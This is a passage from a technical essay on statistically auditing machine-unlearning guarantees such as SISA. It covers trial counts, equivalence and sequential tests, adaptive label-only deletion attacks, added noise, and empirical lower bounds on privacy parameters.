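Showing that SISA is imperfect required far fewer than 300 trials. If the true rate is 0.97, roughly the rate for CIFAR-10 with two shards, ten trials give at least nine ones about 97 per cent of the time, which is enough to reject a rate of one half. The other 290 trials help measure the size of the failure, since even ten ones out of ten would put the lower limit at only 0.69 and the bound on ε at about 0.5.

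They would also be needed if the failure were less blatant. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a formula for the number of trials. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with a power of 80 per cent, it becomes

$$n\;\ge\;\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5+0.84\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{|q-0.5|}\right)^{2}.$$

The formula divides by the distance from one half and squares the result, so detecting a deviation half as large takes about four times as many trials. Gupta and colleagues report that a trial took one to six minutes on a single Nvidia V100 graphics processor. The table combines these figures. Its second column gives the smallest α that would permit the rate when β and γ are zero.

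| True rate q | α needed to permit it | Power with 300 trials | Trials for 80% power | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.18 | 93% | 194 | 3 to 19 hours |
| 0.58 | 0.15 | 78% | 305 | 5 to 31 hours |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 39% | 783 | 13 to 78 hours |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 6% | 19,620 | 14 to 82 days |

With 300 trials, the test reliably detects a rate of 0.60, usually detects 0.58, and misses 0.55 more often than not. At 0.51 it rejects about 6 per cent of the time, hardly more often than it would reject a perfect algorithm.

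The trials are independent, so an auditor can spread them over many machines. With 100 processors, even the slowest case in the table would take less than a day. But these were small networks trained on small images. If one trial took a day, as it easily might for a larger model, 300 trials would take 300 machine-days and 19,620 would take nearly 54 machine-years. Auditors of expensive models will therefore often be able to detect only gross failures.

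A company that wants to pass has an incentive to run few trials. If the true rate is 0.60 and the company runs only 20 trials, it has about an 87 per cent chance of getting an interval that contains 0.50. A report of a passed test should therefore state the number of trials and the smallest deviation from 0.50 that they could reliably have detected.

### When the interval contains one half

Suppose an auditor tests another unlearning algorithm and finds 156 ones in 300 trials, which gives an exact 95 per cent interval of about 0.46 to 0.58. Like the coin that landed heads 54 times, this result neither falsifies nor confirms the null hypothesis. If the true rate were 0.55, a count of 156 or lower would still occur about 16 per cent of the time. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls reading such a result as "no difference" one of the most widespread mistakes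 in the scientific literature.

No amount of data can show that q is exactly one half. An equivalence test can show that it is close. The auditor first states a margin, meaning the largest deviation that would be too small to matter, and then reverses the burden of proof. The null hypotheses are now that q lies above the margin and that q lies below it, and the auditor has to reject both. At the 5 per cent level this is the same as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. (It is 90 rather than 95 because each of the two tests gets its own 5 per cent.)

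Choosing the margin requires judgement, and Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing it before collecting the data. By convention in drug testing, a generic drug counts as equivalent to the original if the 90 per cent interval for a ratio comparing the two falls between 0.80 and 1.25, according to Tomek and colleagues.

The deletion guarantee itself provides a natural margin. When β and γ are zero, it limits the probabilities of the event and its opposite to at most e^α/2 each, so q can differ from one half by at most (e^α − 1)/2. A company's claim that α is about 0.095 therefore implies that q lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

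Three hundred trials are almost useless for showing that the true probability of a one is within 0.05 of 0.5. The 90 per cent interval would fit between 0.45 and 0.55 only if the auditor got exactly 150 ones, which happens less than 5 per cent of the time even with a perfect algorithm. Giving a perfect algorithm an 80 per cent chance of passing would take about 850 trials, or more than 21,000 if the margin were 0.01 instead of 0.05.

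With enough data, an algorithm can fail the ordinary test and pass the equivalence test. If 20,000 trials give an estimate of 0.51 for q, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.503 to 0.517. This interval refutes the perfect guarantee but also shows that q is well within 0.05 of one half. A regulator might reasonably accept such an algorithm if nobody had promised the perfect guarantee.

Equivalence tests in unlearning are easy to misread. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether an unlearning method returns language models to how they behaved before fine-tuning on literary texts. The margin is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of the comparisons establishes equivalence within it. Some measures change by more than the margin, such as similarity of plot structure, which falls from 0.98 to 0.79. But one Dutch measure fails the test even though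 it moves only from 1.0 to 0.979, well inside the margin. The paper concludes that equivalence "is therefore rejected", which is too strong for that measure. The test failed to establish equivalence, which can happen simply because there are too few data.

The other paper, *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026), finds statistically equivalent results on CIFAR-10, but only among three versions of an unlearning method. The first changes only the parameters that seem most relevant to the forget set, the second changes an equally large random selection, and the third changes all of them. All three left the deleted class of images about 52 percentage points easier to recover from the network's internal representations than full retraining, the benchmark, did.

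An equivalence test on q covers one event, one deletion strategy and one dataset, whereas the guarantee covers all events, strategies and datasets. Passing the test therefore cannot establish the guarantee, although a violation in a single event would refute it. With enough trials, even the company that ignores every request would pass at any margin.

### Repeated looks and many statistics

The 5 per cent error rate holds only if the auditor fixed the number of trials in advance. If, to save trials, the auditor checks the interval as results come in and stops once it excludes one half, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks, a nominal 5 per cent test rejects a true null hypothesis about 14 per cent of the time, and with ten checks about 19 per cent. Exact intervals do slightly better because they are conservative. If the auditor kept running trials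 and checking without limit, the test would eventually reject any algorithm, even full retraining.

Fixing the number of trials beforehand avoids this, but *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that users of such audits don't know how many runs they need. Too few give an inconclusive result, and too many waste computing time, which discourages people from auditing algorithms that need a lot of computation. The paper proposes a sequential audit, which the auditor can stop at any point while still controlling the error rate.

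*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains such methods as bets against the null hypothesis. Suppose the auditor starts with one euro of imaginary money and, before each trial, stakes 80 per cent of the current total at even odds on the trial giving a 1. A 1 multiplies the money by 1.8 and a 0 by 0.2. If q is one half, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most one in 20, however long the auditor plays. The auditor can therefore check the total after every trial and reject the null hypothesis on reaching 20 euros, with at most a 5 per cent chance of rejecting it when it is true.

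Six ones in a row are enough, since 1.8⁶ is about 34. If the true rate were 0.97, an auditor of SISA would have an 83 per cent chance of finishing after six trials, which would take between 6 and 36 minutes on the V100. If the true rate were 0.55, though, an auditor who kept staking 80 per cent would almost certainly lose nearly everything, so detecting subtle failures requires smaller stakes and many more trials.

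Testing several statistics, or several datasets, inflates false alarms in the same way. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Gupta and colleagues report six 95 per cent confidence intervals for experiments without noise. If the experiments are independent, the chance that all six intervals contain their true rates is only about 74 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence in all six at once, the correction allows each an error rate of 0.05/6, or about 0.8 per cent. For a count of 292 out of 300, this lowers the exact lower limit from 0.948 to 0.938, and the bound on ε from 2.27 to 2.09. Results this lopsided easily remain significant after the correction, but a result with a lower limit of 0.502 would not.

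The correction works only if the auditor counts every test, including those left out of the report. This is hard when the statistic has an adjustable threshold, because every value tried is another test. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) sets a grid of thresholds using separate calibration runs, then computes Clopper–Pearson limits from new runs. It divides the permitted error among all the thresholds and both kinds of error rate, so with ten thresholds and a total permitted error of 5 per cent, each limit is allowed 0.25 per cent. The auditor may then report whichever threshold gives the strongest result, because the limits hold for all ten together.

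## Can the test work when only the system's final answers are visible?

In the sub-model test, the requester guessed each image's shard from the confidence of every sub-model. Most companies publish only the ensemble's answer, but this does not always keep the shards hidden. Gupta and colleagues prove that SISA's guarantee can fail even when the requester sees only predicted labels, and they support the proof with an experiment on handwritten digits.

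### A dataset in which every record appears twice

The proof uses a simple learning algorithm. Every record appears twice in the training data, and the company assigns each copy at random to one of three shards. Each shard's sub-model is a lookup table that returns the correct label for records in that shard and a blank for anything else. The ensemble returns whichever answer gets at least two of the three votes, and a blank counts as a vote.

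If the two copies of a record are in different shards, two sub-models have learned the label and outvote the third. If both copies are in the same shard, only one sub-model has learned the label, and the other two outvote it. Two copies can be placed in three shards in nine equally likely ways, six of which put them in different shards. The ensemble therefore answers correctly for about two thirds of the records, and each answer reveals whether that record's copies are in different shards.

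Suppose there are 60 pairs. The requester looks up each one, finds that the ensemble gets about 40 right, and has both copies in those pairs deleted. In each of the remaining 20 or so pairs, both copies are in the same shard. SISA leaves them there, so the ensemble now returns a blank for every record it still holds, and its accuracy on them is zero. Full retraining would reassign the copies to shards, and accuracy would return to about two thirds.

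People could carry out this strategy without coordination or technical skill. Each person would ask the system about themselves and request deletion if it answered correctly.

### Why no finite α is enough

Let $m$ be the number of pairs left after the deletions, and let $E$ be the event that the ensemble answers every remaining record wrongly. To keep the argument short, suppose that the company handles the requester's list as one batch. Given that list, $E$ is certain under SISA. Under full retraining, each pair has a one in three chance of landing in a single shard, independently of the others, so

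$$\Pr[E \text{ under retraining}]=\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{m}=3^{-m}.$$

With ten pairs left, this is 1 in 59,049, or about 0.000017. The unlearning guarantee would require

$$1\;\le\;e^{\alpha}\cdot 3^{-m}+\beta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha\;\ge\;m\ln 3+\ln(1-\beta).$$

For $m=10$ and β = 1/4, α must be at least 10.7. The bound grows by about 1.1 with each additional pair, so any fixed α is too small once the dataset is large enough. Even α = 20, which would let an event become 485 million times as likely, is too small when 19 pairs remain.

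The guarantee is still broken even though it allows exceptions for a portion γ of request sequences. If the dataset starts with 60 pairs, at least ten remain in more than 99 per cent of cases. For any chosen $m$, a large enough dataset brings the probability that at least $m$ pairs remain as close to 1 as one likes. Gupta and colleagues state the theorem for β and γ below 1/4, but the argument for the batch version given here works for any values below 1.

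This is a much stronger refutation than the sub-model test could give, because that test relies on an event with probability one half under retraining, and that probability can at most double. It also takes very few trials. If α were 7, a trial with ten pairs left would end in zero accuracy less than 2 per cent of the time, so an auditor who saw this happen once could reject α = 7 at the 5 per cent level. If ten out of ten trials ended this way, the exact 95 per cent interval would put the rate of zero accuracy above 0.69, and α would have to be at least 10.6.

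However, the theorem shows only that some SISA-type algorithms fail in this way. Unlike a lookup table, which has no information about records outside its shard, a neural network trained on one shard usually classifies most of those records correctly too. A correct vote from such a sub-model therefore reveals much less about which shard contains a record.

### Handwritten digits

The experiment by Gupta and colleagues falls between the lookup tables and a practical classifier. They took 1,000 MNIST images of zeros and ones and used a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image, as long as the distance between the two is within a threshold of 6.5. Test accuracy was about 91.2 per cent, which is low for a task that simple classifiers can do almost perfectly. The threshold probably lowered it.

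Here the effect comes from similar images rather than exact copies. Suppose an image has only a few close matches in the training data. If the matches are spread over several shards, several sub-models classify the image correctly, but if they are all in one shard, most sub-models do not. Deleting images that the ensemble classifies correctly therefore tends to leave images whose matches are concentrated in too few shards, and SISA keeps those matches in their original shards.

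Gupta and colleagues ran 200 trials and counted how often accuracy fell below a cutoff, both after adaptive deletions under SISA and after full retraining. They computed a 97.5 per cent confidence interval for each rate. The intervals no longer overlapped after 200 or more deletions, which is at least a fifth of the dataset.

So the failure also occurs in systems other than lookup tables. But a nearest-neighbour rule with a threshold still depends heavily on individual training images, and the experiment gives no direct evidence about ensembles of neural networks that publish only labels.

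### Estimating the null value by retraining

In the lookup example, counting gives the probability of zero accuracy under retraining. With real images, the auditor cannot calculate this probability. Some of the images left after the deletions had unlucky placements, and retraining would help those. Others are odd, like a 0 that looks like a 6, and would be hard to classify however the company divided the data. The auditor cannot tell in advance how many of each kind there are.

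A fall in accuracy after deletions is not by itself evidence against the company. Cianfarani and Cohen designed requesters that try to damage a model as much as possible by deleting the records that contribute most to its accuracy. In their image classification experiments, these requesters did noticeably more damage than random deletion. Full retraining cannot undo this damage, because the records are gone.

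Swapping shard halves, which fixed the null value at one half in the sub-model test, does not work here either, because the ensemble gives only one accuracy figure. The auditor has to estimate the null value by repeatedly retraining on the images that remain after the deletions. The test is therefore "label-only" just for the requester, and the auditor needs as much access as before. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) bases its audit on the same kind of comparison, between groups of models retrained with many random seeds. A model's owner or an appointed auditor can realistically arrange such a comparison.

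The retraining must also use the company's exact settings. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* points out that a sensitive test will detect a difference between two sets of models retrained from scratch if the sets used different parameters. An auditor who guessed the distance threshold as 6.0 instead of 6.5 might reject a company that had retrained perfectly.

The auditor estimates two rates, so the test must control two sampling errors. Gupta and colleagues use 97.5 per cent intervals, which amounts to a Bonferroni correction for two intervals. If the intervals don't overlap, the auditor can reject the hypothesis that the rates are equal at the 5 per cent level. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere, 2026) divides the permitted error between two bounds in the same way.

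Waiting for the intervals to separate keeps false alarms rare but misses some differences that an ordinary test would detect. In a typical case from the simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, two 95 per cent intervals failed to overlap only about 0.5 per cent of the time when there was no real difference, and intervals of about 84 per cent came closest to an ordinary 5 per cent test. With 97.5 per cent intervals, the false alarm rate is even lower.

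Comparing the two counts directly has more power than checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses Fisher's exact test for this. Suppose accuracy falls below the cutoff in 60 of 200 trials after unlearning and in 40 of 200 separate retrainings. If the two rates were equal, the 100 low results would be a random selection from all 400 runs, and the chance that 60 or more came from the unlearning group would be about 1.4 per cent. Fisher's test therefore rejects equal rates at the 5 per cent level. The 97.5 per cent intervals, roughly 0.23 to 0.38 and 0.14 to 0.27, overlap, so they would not have shown a difference.

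Ding and colleagues also extend the test to guarantees that allow some difference between unlearning and retraining. Suppose the company claims only that no event becomes more than twice as likely, and the counts are 160 after unlearning and 40 after retraining. The auditor tosses a fair coin for each of the 160 and keeps those that land heads, about 80. If the true ratio were exactly two, this reduced count would follow the same distribution as the retraining count, so Fisher's test can compare them. Counts of 80 and 40 differ too much for chance to be a likely explanation, so the auditor rejects the claim. Because the coin tosses add randomness, Ding and colleagues repeat this step and average the results.

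Having to estimate the null value also limits how large an α the auditor can refute. If an event happened in all 200 unlearning trials and in none of 200 retrainings, one-sided 97.5 per cent bounds would put the first rate above 0.982 and the second below 0.018, so α would be at least about 4.0. In the lookup example, ten trials were enough to establish a lower bound of 10.6 because the auditor knew the null probability exactly. An auditor who had to estimate it would need more than 80,000 retrainings without the event to establish a lower bound of even 10.

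The auditor can recover a known null value by randomising the deletions. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, the auditor randomly chooses which batches of data go into the forget set, then tries to guess the assignment from the unlearned model. If unlearning is perfect, the guesses match only by chance, at a rate the auditor knows without retraining. But random deletions are non-adaptive, so this design would not detect the failure that Gupta and colleagues found.

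### Choosing the cutoff

Zero was the obvious cutoff for the lookup tables. For the digits, Gupta and colleagues used a grid search to pick the cutoff with the largest gap between the unlearning and retraining rates. This is a sensible way to find a good test statistic, but it favours cutoffs where chance exaggerated the gap, so confidence intervals computed from the same trials would be too optimistic.

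Medical researchers have made the same mistake with tumour markers, splitting patients into high and low groups at whichever level of the marker gave the most significant difference in survival. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, put the resulting false positive rate at around 40 per cent instead of the nominal 5 per cent. In one breast cancer study he discusses, a reported p-value of 0.0224 (the chance of a result at least that extreme if the marker had no effect) became 0.29 after correction.

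Choosing the cutoff after seeing the results would also make spurious gaps much more common in a deletion test. Suppose there is no true difference between unlearning and retraining, and the auditor runs each 200 times. If the auditor fixes one cutoff in advance, near the middle of the range of accuracies, the two rates differ by 0.10 or more in about 5 per cent of audits. If the auditor can choose any cutoff after seeing the results, at least one cutoff gives a gap that large in about 27 per cent of audits.

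The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test corrects for this search by comparing the largest gap over all possible cutoffs with the largest gap expected by chance. The table gives the approximate gap needed to reject at the 5 per cent level with 200 runs of each procedure, for rates near one half.

| Method | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Null value known to be one half | 0.08 |
| Null value estimated, cutoff fixed in advance, Fisher's test | 0.11 |
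| Null value estimated, any cutoff allowed, Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.14 |
| Two 97.5 per cent intervals that do not overlap | 0.17 |

The caution of requiring non-overlapping intervals may therefore make up for the search. When the two rates are near the middle of the scale, intervals that don't overlap imply a gap large enough to pass the corrected test too. This doesn't hold near the ends of the scale, where results of 0 out of 200 and 11 out of 200 give separate intervals with a gap of only 0.055. The digits result also holds at every deletion count from 200 up, which makes a lucky cutoff a less likely explanation, but only somewhat less likely if the later counts come from continuing the same runs.

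Running fresh trials is a cleaner solution. Ding and colleagues' program searches many candidate events, then runs the algorithm again and tests only the selected event on the new outputs. Similarly, in an audit of PrivDPR, a program that publishes artificial versions of private networks, D'Silva and colleagues used 200 runs to choose a threshold and the direction of the comparison, and 200 new ones to compute the confidence bounds. For the digits experiment, this would mean choosing and recording the cutoff using one set of trials, then repeating both the deletions and the retraining with new seeds.

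Using separate runs to select the statistic would also let the auditor of a label-only system explore alternatives to overall accuracy, such as accuracy on one class of images. The choice of statistic can determine whether the test detects a violation. On one pair of test networks, D'Silva and colleagues detected PrivDPR's violation by counting the connections in the published network. When they instead used the highest PageRank score, a measure of how central a node is, the result was inconclusive.

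## Does adding noise restore the guarantee or only defeat the test?

SISA fails against adaptive requests because its published output reveals how the company divided the records. Gupta and colleagues prove that if the output reveals little enough about the algorithm's random choices, a guarantee for non-adaptive requests also holds, with weaker parameters, for adaptive ones. They also repeat the sub-model test with noise added during training. At the highest noise levels the test no longer rejects, but even that noise is far too weak for the theorem to give a useful guarantee.

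### Privacy for the random seeds

Differential privacy is usually used to protect training records, but here it protects random seeds. Suppose the company draws all its randomness at the start, as one seed per shard, and each seed determines which records enter the shard and how training on them runs. The company's published output is (ε, δ)-differentially private in the seeds if replacing any one seed raises the probability of any published outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. This does not protect the people in the training data. A company that published its entire training set would satisfy the condition even with ε = δ = 0, because the list of records does not depend on the seeds.

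The proof starts from the fact that the requester works out each request from what the company has published. Further computation on a differentially private output cannot make it reveal more, so the list of requests is also differentially private in the seeds. The next step uses max-information, which measures how much more likely a combination of seeds and requests is than it would be if the two were independent. Gupta and colleagues take from earlier work a bound on max-information for differentially private algorithms. With $m$ independent seeds, it involves two quantities:

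$$\varepsilon'=O\!\left(\varepsilon^2m+m\sqrt{\delta/\varepsilon}\right),\qquad \delta'=e^{-\varepsilon^2m}+O\!\left(m\sqrt{\delta/\varepsilon}\right).$$

The O stands for a constant factor that the theorem leaves unspecified. Write $r$ for the seeds and $u$ for the requests. For all but a portion √δ′ of request sequences, every event $F$ concerning the seeds satisfies

$$\Pr[r\in F\mid u]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon'}\Pr[r\in F]+\sqrt{\delta'} .$$

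The probability on the right is the one for fresh seeds, drawn without regard to the requests. Even after seeing the requests, one can therefore treat the seeds as fresh, at the price of a factor e^ε′ and an extra √δ′. Requests cannot depend on fresh seeds, so the non-adaptive guarantee applies. Combining the two inequalities turns an (α, β, γ) guarantee for non-adaptive requests into one for adaptive requests with

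$$\alpha'=\alpha+\varepsilon',\qquad \beta'=e^{\varepsilon'}\beta+\sqrt{\delta'},\qquad \gamma'=\gamma+\sqrt{\delta'} .$$

The theorem requires ε to be at most 1/2 and δ to be smaller than ε.

### What a company would have to do

The seeds must be independent, so Gupta and colleagues change how SISA forms its shards. In the original scheme, a record in one shard cannot be in another, which makes the shards depend on each other. In the new version, each of the $k$ shards includes each record with probability 1/k, regardless of the other shards. With three shards, about 30 per cent of records are in no shard and 26 per cent are in more than one. To delete a record, the company retrains every sub-model that used it, an average of one per record.

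The company keeps the sub-models secret and publishes only the result of a noisy vote. One way to run such a vote is the exponential mechanism, which picks a label with $v$ votes with probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon_0v/2}$. Popular labels are more likely to win, but no single sub-model can change the odds by much. Each answer costs ε₀ of privacy, and the costs add up. After about

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8\,\varepsilon_0^2\ln(1/\delta)}$$

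answers, the company has used up its privacy budget. It must then retrain the whole ensemble with new seeds, which resets the budget.

Under these formulas, if the company wants β and γ to be 0.05, ε²k must be at least 6, because δ′ is at least e^(−ε²k). But ε²k also appears in ε′, so even if the unspecified constant were 1, α would be about 6, and an event could be about 400 times as likely as under full retraining.

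The noise would also make the answers less accurate. If the company had 100 sub-models and wanted to answer 1,000 queries between full retrainings, ε₀ could be at most about 0.0005 (with δ at 10⁻¹³, to keep the other error terms small). With two possible labels, the published answer would then match a unanimous vote only 50.6 per cent of the time. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their constants give no useful parameters in most realistic settings, and hope later work will improve them.

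### The noise experiments

The experiments use a different kind of noise, and they publish the sub-models instead of a vote. Gupta and colleagues train each sub-model with DP-SGD, a standard method that limits how much any one image can influence a training step and then adds random noise to the step. The noise multiplier sets the amount. This makes it harder to tell which sub-model trained on which image, so it hides the division into shards indirectly. The results for CIFAR-10 with two shards, again from 300 trials per setting, are as follows:

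| Noise multiplier | 95% interval for q | Correct shard guesses | Ensemble accuracy before deletion | Ensemble accuracy after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.947 to 0.987 | 65.5% | 52.1% | 44.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.797 to 0.881 | 58.7% | 47.5% | 43.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.638 to 0.744 | 56.7% | 45.2% | 41.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.493 to 0.607 | 55.0% | 42.7% | 39.9% |

At a multiplier of 0.3, the interval includes one half, so the test no longer rejects the perfect guarantee. Gupta and colleagues call the loss of accuracy modest, but it is 4.9 percentage points after the deletions and 9.4 points before them, and a company that never faces a mass deletion would have the larger loss.

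With six shards, the CIFAR-10 interval falls from 0.890–0.952 without noise to 0.670–0.772 at a noise multiplier of 0.22 and 0.490–0.603 at 0.3. Accuracy after deletion falls from 50.7 to 48.7 and then 45.5 per cent. On MNIST, much more noise can be added with less loss of accuracy. With two shards, the interval falls from 0.927–0.976 to 0.769–0.857, 0.587–0.697 and 0.497–0.610 as the multiplier rises to 0.8, 1.3 and 1.6, while accuracy after deletion falls only from 96.2 to 94.9 per cent.

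The experiments suggest that this particular attack no longer works, but they cannot support the conclusion that the guarantee now holds. An interval that contains one half does not confirm the null hypothesis, and the theorem gives no useful bound at these noise levels.

Even the first conclusion is doubtful. At the highest noise level in each of the six experiments, the interval only just includes one half, with lower limits between 0.477 and 0.497. The midpoints are all above one half and together correspond to about 986 ones in 1,800 trials, or 54.8 per cent. If you tossed a fair coin 1,800 times, the number of heads would be that far from 900 less than once in 10,000 attempts. So the attack probably still works slightly in at least some of the experiments, but 300 trials are too few to show it in any one of them.

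The requester's guesses also remain better than chance. On MNIST with two shards, the highest noise level lowers the share of correct guesses only from 54.0 to 52.7 per cent. Out of every 1,000 images in each shard, the deletions then leave about 473 in the first and 527 in the second, compared with 460 and 540 without noise. Two thirds of the imbalance remains, yet q falls from about 0.95 to 0.55. The noise seems to have made accuracy a poor measure of the imbalance between the shards more than it has hidden the shards themselves.

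On CIFAR-10 the noise hides more, but the deletions still leave about 3,600 images in one shard and 4,400 in the other, a split that full retraining would almost never produce.

No improvement in the constants could make the theorem informative at the highest noise level. The list of deletions reveals the requester's guess for each of the 16,000 images. At this noise level about 55 per cent of the guesses are right, which would happen less than once in 10³⁵ attempts if the requests were independent of the division. To allow for such an unlikely result, ε′ would have to be about 80, unless δ′ were large enough to make the bound useless anyway. The guarantee itself might still hold with a much smaller α, since it concerns only the final sub-models, which may reveal little about the division.

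### What a stronger requester might detect

Gupta and colleagues' requester uses a simple rule. One obvious improvement would be to delete more images, leaving only those for which the second sub-model is more confident than the first by the widest margin. Guesses about these images should be right more often than average, so the remaining shards would be more lopsided.

The auditor could also replace accuracy with a more direct measure, such as which half of the sub-models is more confident, on average, about the remaining images. Full retraining would still give a probability of one half, by the same symmetry argument. After SISA, the second sub-model would have trained on most of the remaining images, so it might be more confident about them even if it is no more accurate on new images.

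A requester could also look at the models repeatedly and adjust later requests. Cianfarani and Cohen designed requesters to damage a model, and those that adjusted did far more damage, even though the company honestly retrained after every batch of deletions. After 9,000 of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images were deleted, accuracy was 83.2 per cent when the deletions were random, 81.6 per cent when the requester had ranked the images only once, and 62.7 per cent when the requester recomputed the ranking after every 1,000 deletions.

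Two other requesters gained almost nothing from updating their plans, including one that used a much more elaborate membership inference attack than the requester in the SISA test. Repeated looks therefore don't guarantee a stronger attack.

These experiments do not show how SISA with noise would fare. Cianfarani and Cohen prove that under full retraining, the best possible requester who knows the whole training set gains nothing from watching the updates, because they can plan the best deletions in advance. Under SISA, such a requester would still not know how the data is divided into shards, so watching the published models could help them.

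### A leak that retraining does not stop

In *Forget Unlearning*, Rishav Chourasia and Neil Shah object that even a company that meets the adaptive guarantee perfectly may not have deleted anyone's data in a meaningful sense. Their simplest example is a company that publishes the sum of its records. The records are either −2, −1 and 2, or −2, 1 and 2, so the sum is −1 or 1. Suppose people with negative records request deletion when the sum is negative, and people with positive records do so when it is positive. Then only the 2 remains in the first case, and only the −2 in the second. The company recomputes the sum from scratch in either case, but an outsider who knows how people react can tell from the final sum alone whether the deleted middle record was −1 or 1.

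In the extreme case mentioned earlier, the company publishes the median of its records, and requests replace records instead of removing them. A requester reads the first published median and replaces one record after another with copies of it. When the person whose record was the median then has it replaced, the published median is very likely to stay the same. If that replacement is the tenth request, an outsider can identify the deleted record from the new median with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

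Since full retraining leaks the record too, the sub-model test could never detect this.

Chourasia and Shah's second objection applies even to non-adaptive requests. The guarantee covers one release at a time, so a company that keeps hidden data between requests could reveal a little about a deleted record in each release without breaking the guarantee, and eventually reveal everything about it.

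Their alternative, which does not mention retraining, requires the published model to be nearly indistinguishable from the output of some procedure that never saw the deleted record or any request influenced by it. It also forbids storing secret data that deleted records may have influenced, so a company could not keep SISA's sub-models secret and release only their vote.

Chourasia and Shah prove their own theorem extending deletion guarantees from non-adaptive to adaptive requests, but it requires differential privacy for the remaining training records rather than the seeds. If the deletion bound is 0.1 for non-adaptive requests and the privacy bound is 0.05, the bound for a requester who sees 20 published models is 0.1 + 20 × 0.05, or 1.1. They also show that some privacy for the remaining records is necessary, because otherwise other people's requests can preserve information about someone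 whose data has been deleted.

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) replies that this definition is too strict in some ways and too lax in others. It rules out publishing an exact sum, and even running an ordinary message board. Suppose someone has Alice's message removed, and then has Bob's removed if Alice's message mentioned him, or Charlie's if it did not. Anyone who knows this rule can tell from the board afterwards whether Alice's deleted message mentioned Bob. No board that simply removes messages on request can prevent this. The example also weakens the original objection, because the leak comes from how people choose which messages to delete and would occur without any trained model.

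Cohen and colleagues argue that the definition is too lax because it also judges each release separately. They describe an algorithm that first publishes a random string of bits and then, after a deletion, publishes the same string with the bits flipped wherever the deleted record has a 1. Each string alone is random, but comparing the two reveals the record. Chourasia and Shah had excluded attacks that use earlier releases, arguing that the right to erasure does not cover what was public before the request. The dispute is therefore partly about what the law should protect.

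### Guarantees that still assume independent requests

Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, avoid the problem by assuming that requests do not depend on the published models. In their view, the usual definition of unlearning for a series of requests is otherwise not well posed. Their algorithm takes a few noisy training steps on the remaining data after each request. They compare the result with the model that the same process would have produced if the deleted group had never been in the training set.

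Benarroch and colleagues also assume that requests do not depend on one another, and they tested what happens when they do. In the test, an attacker sees the final model's parameters and tries to tell whether a certain user's data was deleted from the training set or was never in it. The certified level was 0.30, meaning this should be no easier than telling apart two bell curves whose centres are 0.30 standard deviations apart. The user was an artificial worst case, with 16 copies of one wrongly labelled digit, and the researchers ran the process 1,024 times with this user and 1,024 times without.

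When the company deleted all 16 copies in one request, the measured level was 0.15, well within the limit. When the user split them over two, four or eight requests and the company certified each one separately, the level rose to 0.36, 0.56 and 0.91. For an ordinary user, it never exceeded 0.14. No user chose requests in response to a published model, so dependence between requests was enough to invalidate the certificate.

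Benarroch and colleagues recommend certifying dependent requests jointly, which kept the attack within the limit. The company would have to know which requests are dependent. If hundreds of people leave after reading about the same privacy attack, for example, it may have no way of knowing that their requests are connected.

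## How can an audit measure how far a guarantee fails?

Rejecting the claim of perfect deletion does not show how serious the failure is. To find out more, the auditor can test whether ε could be 0.5, then 1, and so on, until a value is not rejected. The largest rejected value is an empirical lower bound on ε, written ε_LB, such as the 2.24 derived earlier from the sub-model test. As Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) explain in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, a lower bound with 95 per cent confidence will be no higher than the true ε in at least 95 per cent of audits. It may be lower than the true ε by any amount.

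### Telling two sets of models apart

Researchers first developed these audits to check the ε claimed for differentially private training. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) trained 500 models on an ordinary dataset and 500 on a copy with a few unusual records planted in it. They then tried to tell from each model which dataset it was trained on.

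Suppose the auditor guesses "planted" or "ordinary" for each model. Let FP be the share of ordinary models that the auditor wrongly calls planted, and FN the share of planted models wrongly called ordinary. The guess "planted" then has probability 1 − FN for one set of models and FP for the other, so the guarantee requires 1 − FN ≤ e^ε·FP + δ. The same holds with the two sets exchanged. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, replace each error rate with the upper limit of its Clopper–Pearson interval, marked here with a bar, and solve for ε:

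$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{LB}}=\max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\overline{FP}}{\overline{FN}},\;\ln\frac{1-\delta-\overline{FN}}{\overline{FP}}\right\}.$$

With few runs, this formula gives a bound of zero even if every guess is correct. Suppose the auditor trains five models of each kind and identifies all ten correctly. At 97.5 per cent confidence, zero errors in five attempts are compatible with a true error rate of up to 52 per cent. The fraction inside the logarithm is then 0.48/0.52, which is less than one, so the bound is zero. With ten models of each kind and no errors, the bound would be 0.81.

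As in the sub-model test, the number of runs limits how large a bound an audit can report. With 500 models of each kind, Jagielski and colleagues could not have reported a bound above 4.54 at 99 per cent confidence, and Nasr and colleagues give 5.60 as the limit for 1,000 trials at 95 per cent. To show that ε is at least 20, an auditor would need about 1.8 billion models of each kind and would have to make no errors.

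### Many guesses from one model

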